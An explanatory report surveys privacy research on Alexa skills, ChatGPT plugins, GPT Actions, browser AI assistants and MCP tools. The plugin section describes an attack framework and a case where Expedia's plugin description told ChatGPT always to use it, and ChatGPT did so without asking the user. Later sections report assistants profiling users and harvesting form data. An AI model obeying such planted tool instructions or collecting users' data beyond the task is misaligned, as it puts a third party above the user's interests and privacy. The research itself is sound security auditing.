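People can also use Alexa without speaking. In November 2026, Rijo (2026) reported in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* that invited customers in the United States could order products by texting a contact called Alexa Shopping. Amazon had not said whether the replies would include ads. Its old assurance about voice recordings does not cover these customers' texts, because they are not voice recordings.

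## What third-party apps collect and disclose, from Alexa skills to ChatGPT

Amazon's statements cover only what Amazon does. A skill's developer can also collect data, under a separate privacy policy, so the team examined the skills' network traffic and compared it with those policies.

### What the skills contacted

Of the 450 skills, four failed to load and the other 446 contacted Amazon. Of those 446, 31 also contacted third parties, and two, Garmin and YouVersion Bible, also contacted their makers' own servers.

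More than two developers may have received data. Amazon's servers forward requests to developers, and the router can't record that step, so a developer could receive every request without appearing in the log. The outside servers in the log are those the Echo contacted directly, and many of them supply or measure audio.

Iqbal and colleagues found nine skills that contacted outside advertising and tracking services. The most common services were Podtrac and Spotify's Megaphone, both audio advertising and tracking companies. Garmin's skill contacted four services: Podtrac, Chartable, Omny and Triton Digital.

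Amazon allows only streaming skills to play ads, yet six non-streaming skills contacted these services. None of the six played an ad, and the researchers could not explain the contacts. Podcasts may be the reason, because publishers often route downloads through a company such as Podtrac, which counts the listener whether or not an ad plays. Two of the fashion skills, Makeup of the Day and Men's Finest Daily Fashion Tip, also contacted National Public Radio, which has no obvious connection to fashion. Alexa may have responded to their sample phrases by playing the news, in which case the log would list the broadcaster's trackers under the skills. The researchers noticed Alexa answering a few generic phrases itself instead of passing them to a skill.

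Iqbal and colleagues write that 9.4% of all traffic supported advertising and tracking, but the figures in their table add up to 8.3%. Of that 8.3%, 6.8 percentage points went to Amazon and 1.5 to third parties. The most prominent tracking server was one that Amazon uses to collect device metrics, so either total probably reflects Amazon monitoring its own devices more than outside advertising. The team found less tracking than earlier researchers had found on smart TVs and virtual-reality headsets. They suggest that Amazon may instead share data from its servers, which they could not detect by monitoring traffic at a router.

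The emulated Echo in the preprint showed some of the data being sent. It sent persistent identifiers while 326 skills were in use, preferences such as language with 434, and device events with 385. Because the emulated device communicated only with Amazon, these figures show what Amazon received while each skill was running. The preprint describes this as collection by the skills, but the developers may have received much less.

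The study could not show that skills themselves target ads. The Echos used for the Smart Home, Wine & Beverages and Navigation & Trip Planners personas contacted no outside companies, yet advertisers' median bids for all three personas were higher than for the control, and the difference was statistically significant for Navigation. Iqbal and colleagues inferred that Amazon plays a crucial role in the targeting, and perhaps the only one. That is plausible, but they did not rule out the possibility that developers also passed data to advertisers from their own servers.

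### What the developers disclosed

To check the privacy policies, the team adapted PoliCheck, a tool other researchers had built for mobile apps. The original version examines an app's traffic to find which types of data go to which companies, then looks for matching statements in the app's policy. The version used in the conference paper could check only the recipients.

The tool labels a disclosure "clear" if the developer names the recipient. Sonos, for instance, tells users that their voice recordings go to the voice partner they have authorised, such as Amazon. The label is "vague" if the developer uses only a general description, as the developer of Charles Stanley Radio does with "external service providers". If the developer mentions no such recipient, the label is "omitted". The tool had no data types to check, so a "clear" label does not mean that the developer has correctly described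 what the recipient gets.

Only 214 of the 450 skills had a link to a privacy policy, and 188 of the links worked. Of those 188 policies, 129 never mentioned Alexa or Amazon. Many were generic documents covering all of a company's products. Ten of the policies clearly disclosed that Amazon collects data, 136 did so vaguely, and 42 omitted it.

Failing to mention Amazon is perhaps the least worrying omission, because anyone using an Alexa skill presumably knows that Amazon is involved, but users have no such reason to expect Podtrac. Of the 32 skills that contacted anyone besides Amazon, only ten had privacy policies, and six of those disclosed at least one such contact, clearly or vaguely. The only clear disclosures came from Garmin and YouVersion Bible, which named themselves. No developer named an outside advertising or tracking company that its skill contacted.

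Ten developers linked to Amazon's privacy policy or terms, which was enough for PoliCheck to classify all their data flows to Amazon as clearly or vaguely disclosed. Other developers could easily do the same, but it would not help users much, because the researchers had found no plain statement about ad targeting in those documents.

The team also checked PoliCheck's results by hand for 100 skills and found about 87% of its labels correct. The errors are too few to change the overall findings, but small differences between categories may not be meaningful.

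### Risks in ChatGPT plugins

In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside companies' services. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained to process and produce text. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined the risks of these plugins. Franziska Roesner had also worked on the Alexa study, and Tadayoshi Kohno is a computer-security researcher at the University of Washington.

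A plugin's developer describes in ordinary language what the plugin does and what data it needs. ChatGPT reads the description, decides when to use the plugin, fills in the requested data and sends it to the developer's server. It then turns the server's response into an answer for the user. For example, the travel company Kayak's plugin requests a flight's departure location, and ChatGPT estimates it if the user has not specified one.

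The researchers built a framework of possible attacks between plugins and users, between plugins and the platform, and between one plugin and another. For instance, a plugin might collect more of a user's data than it needs, or divert requests meant for a competitor. The platform can also be the attacker, perhaps by copying a plugin's data.

They started the framework with attacks already known from websites, phones and smart-home devices, and added others that arise from using ordinary language to control software. They then studied 268 plugins listed on 6 June 2023 and a few later ones. When a plugin's description suggested a risk, they installed the plugin and tried it. They revised the framework as they learned more.

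In the plugin study, Iqbal and colleagues found 35 plugins that could harvest user data. One was PDF Exporter, which turns conversations into documents. In their test, it received login credentials that were part of the conversation, although its developer had stated that the plugin did not collect personal information. Expedia created another kind of risk by instructing ChatGPT always to use its plugin for travel questions. When the researchers installed it alongside two other travel plugins, ChatGPT chose Expedia without asking which they preferred.

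These are risks, and the researchers did not show that any developer had misused the data. Some plugins need the data to work. A PDF converter, for example, has to receive the text it converts. OpenAI thanked the researchers for their report but concluded that the issues did not threaten the security of its platform. The researchers replied that users and plugins were also at risk. At least one plugin developer told them it had already reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

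### What GPT Actions collect

OpenAI later replaced plugins with Actions, which are similar in structure but belong to GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build. In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2025), Wu, Jaff and colleagues, including Iqbal, studied 119,274 GPTs and the 4,592 Actions in them. The paper appeared at the same conference as the Alexa study, two years later.

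The researchers collected the GPTs in May 2024, mostly from unofficial directories, and read the data fields that each Action's developer had declared. Developers described the same information in many ways, and sometimes in different languages. For example, a developer might describe a city field in French as "name of the municipality to search for". Three people and an LLM sorted 1,000 descriptions into types of data to create a classification system. OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified the rest, using the five most similar labelled descriptions as examples each time. The finished system had 145 types in 24 categories. In a manual check of about 2,000 randomly chosen descriptions, GPT-4o had chosen the right type about 92% of the time.

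Nearly half the Actions collected at least five types of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. Search queries were the most common type. Most Actions came from someone other than the GPT's creator, and these collected about 6% more types of data on average.

Some Actions also collected data that OpenAI prohibits them from collecting, including passwords. Wu and colleagues found that 9.1% of GPTs with Actions collected security credentials, mostly API keys, the codes that let one program use another company's service. Only 0.7% collected passwords. These are small shares of all GPTs, since only 4.6% had any Actions. Collecting passwords is still risky, because a stolen password can give someone complete control of an account. One task-management GPT, Cax TaskPal, had an Action that asked for the user's name and password.

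Advertising also appeared in GPTs. Healthy Chef, which suggests recipes, included one Action that received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, and an advertising Action that received the entire query, including any health details. The researchers could tell because the developers had declared the data fields, whereas the Alexa team had only server names for the trackers the Echo contacted.

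Wu and colleagues next used an LLM to compare each Action's declared data with its privacy policy. The LLM picked out the policy's sentences about data collection, then checked each type of data against them. Only 5.8% of Actions disclosed everything they collected. That figure includes vague disclosures, although the abstract describes them as clear. One Action in this group had 20 vague disclosures and no clear ones. Almost half the Actions disclosed more than half of what they collected.

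The tool probably overstated the problem somewhat, because a manual check found that about 13% of the inconsistencies it flagged were false alarms. A third of its errors involved user queries, which it sometimes counted as undisclosed even when the developer had disclosed collecting all user input.

### How skills and LLM apps compare

Amazon and OpenAI both forward users' requests to developers from their own servers, but they limit the data differently. When Iqbal and colleagues studied Alexa, Amazon reduced spoken requests to keywords and required permission before a skill could get an email address or location. With an OpenAI Action, the developer lists the fields and the model fills them in from the conversation. OpenAI left it to developers to ask users for permission.

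Neither Amazon nor OpenAI vetted its apps thoroughly. Amazon has a certification process, but earlier researchers had gotten skills that broke its rules certified. OpenAI had a single reviewer check all plugins before listing them, and later said it might not review apps at all.

OpenAI required a privacy policy for every Action, and Wu and colleagues could download one for 94% of them, compared with 42% of the skills. But many of these policies were of little use. More than a third appeared under several Actions, and some of the most repeated files were blank or belonged to another company, such as Google. A few were tracking pixels, tiny images that companies use to monitor visitors. OpenAI also did not tell users which Actions a GPT contained, so users could not know whose policy to read.

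Auditors of Alexa skills can list the endpoints that the Echo contacts, but they cannot see what data most developers receive. Auditors of ChatGPT Actions can read which fields a developer requests without running the app, though an Action may collect undeclared data or never use a declared field. Wu and colleagues concluded that GPTs collect a lot more data than apps on platforms such as smart speakers. That may be true, but the Alexa study cannot establish it because the researchers could not see most of the data that reached skill developers.

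The low disclosure rates in the two studies also measure different things, so they cannot show whether disclosure has improved. The 2.2% for skills counts the ten whose developers clearly named Amazon as a recipient of data, out of all 450 skills, including those without a policy. The 5.8% for Actions counts those whose developers mentioned every type of data they collected, even vaguely. Including vague disclosures of Amazon's role would raise the figure for skills to 32%.

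Both later papers cite the Alexa study, but neither uses personas or ad bids as that study did. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner list it among the earlier work they drew on for possible attacks. Wu and colleagues cite it as evidence that apps collect too much data. They also cite PoliCheck as an inspiration and use the same five labels as its original version, but they built a new tool.

### Newer assistants and tools

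Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) took an approach closer to the Echo personas in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, an audit of AI assistants that run as browser extensions. They revealed a test user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests to ten assistants, then checked whether the assistants retained the details and adapted their answers. Zubair Shafiq of UC Davis co-wrote this paper and the Alexa study.

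Four assistants, ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider, profiled the user on all five attributes. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs of doing so. A personalised answer does not show that the company also uses the information for advertising. Vekaria and colleagues could also inspect the traffic leaving the browser, which gave more direct evidence of data collection than the Alexa team could get from ad bids. The assistant Merlin collected what users typed into web forms, including a Social Security number on a US tax website, and sent users' queries to Google Analytics.

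Many AI agents now reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call tools on other companies' servers. As with plugins and Actions, developers describe each tool and the data it needs. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) found 101,363 MCP endpoints that listed their tools without requiring a login. Researchers could study the data these tools request much as Wu and colleagues did for Actions.

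Pouryousef and colleagues instead looked for ads in the tools' descriptions and responses, and found evidence of them at only 0.57% of the open endpoints. Just 9.3% of the ads they collected had an explicit sponsored label, and the user may not see that label because the model can leave it out of its answer. Auditors can read an MCP tool's response directly, whereas the Alexa team could not read the traffic between Amazon and a skill. But auditors still cannot see what the tool's operator does with the query, and Pouryousef's team could not access another 159,724 endpoints because they required credentials.
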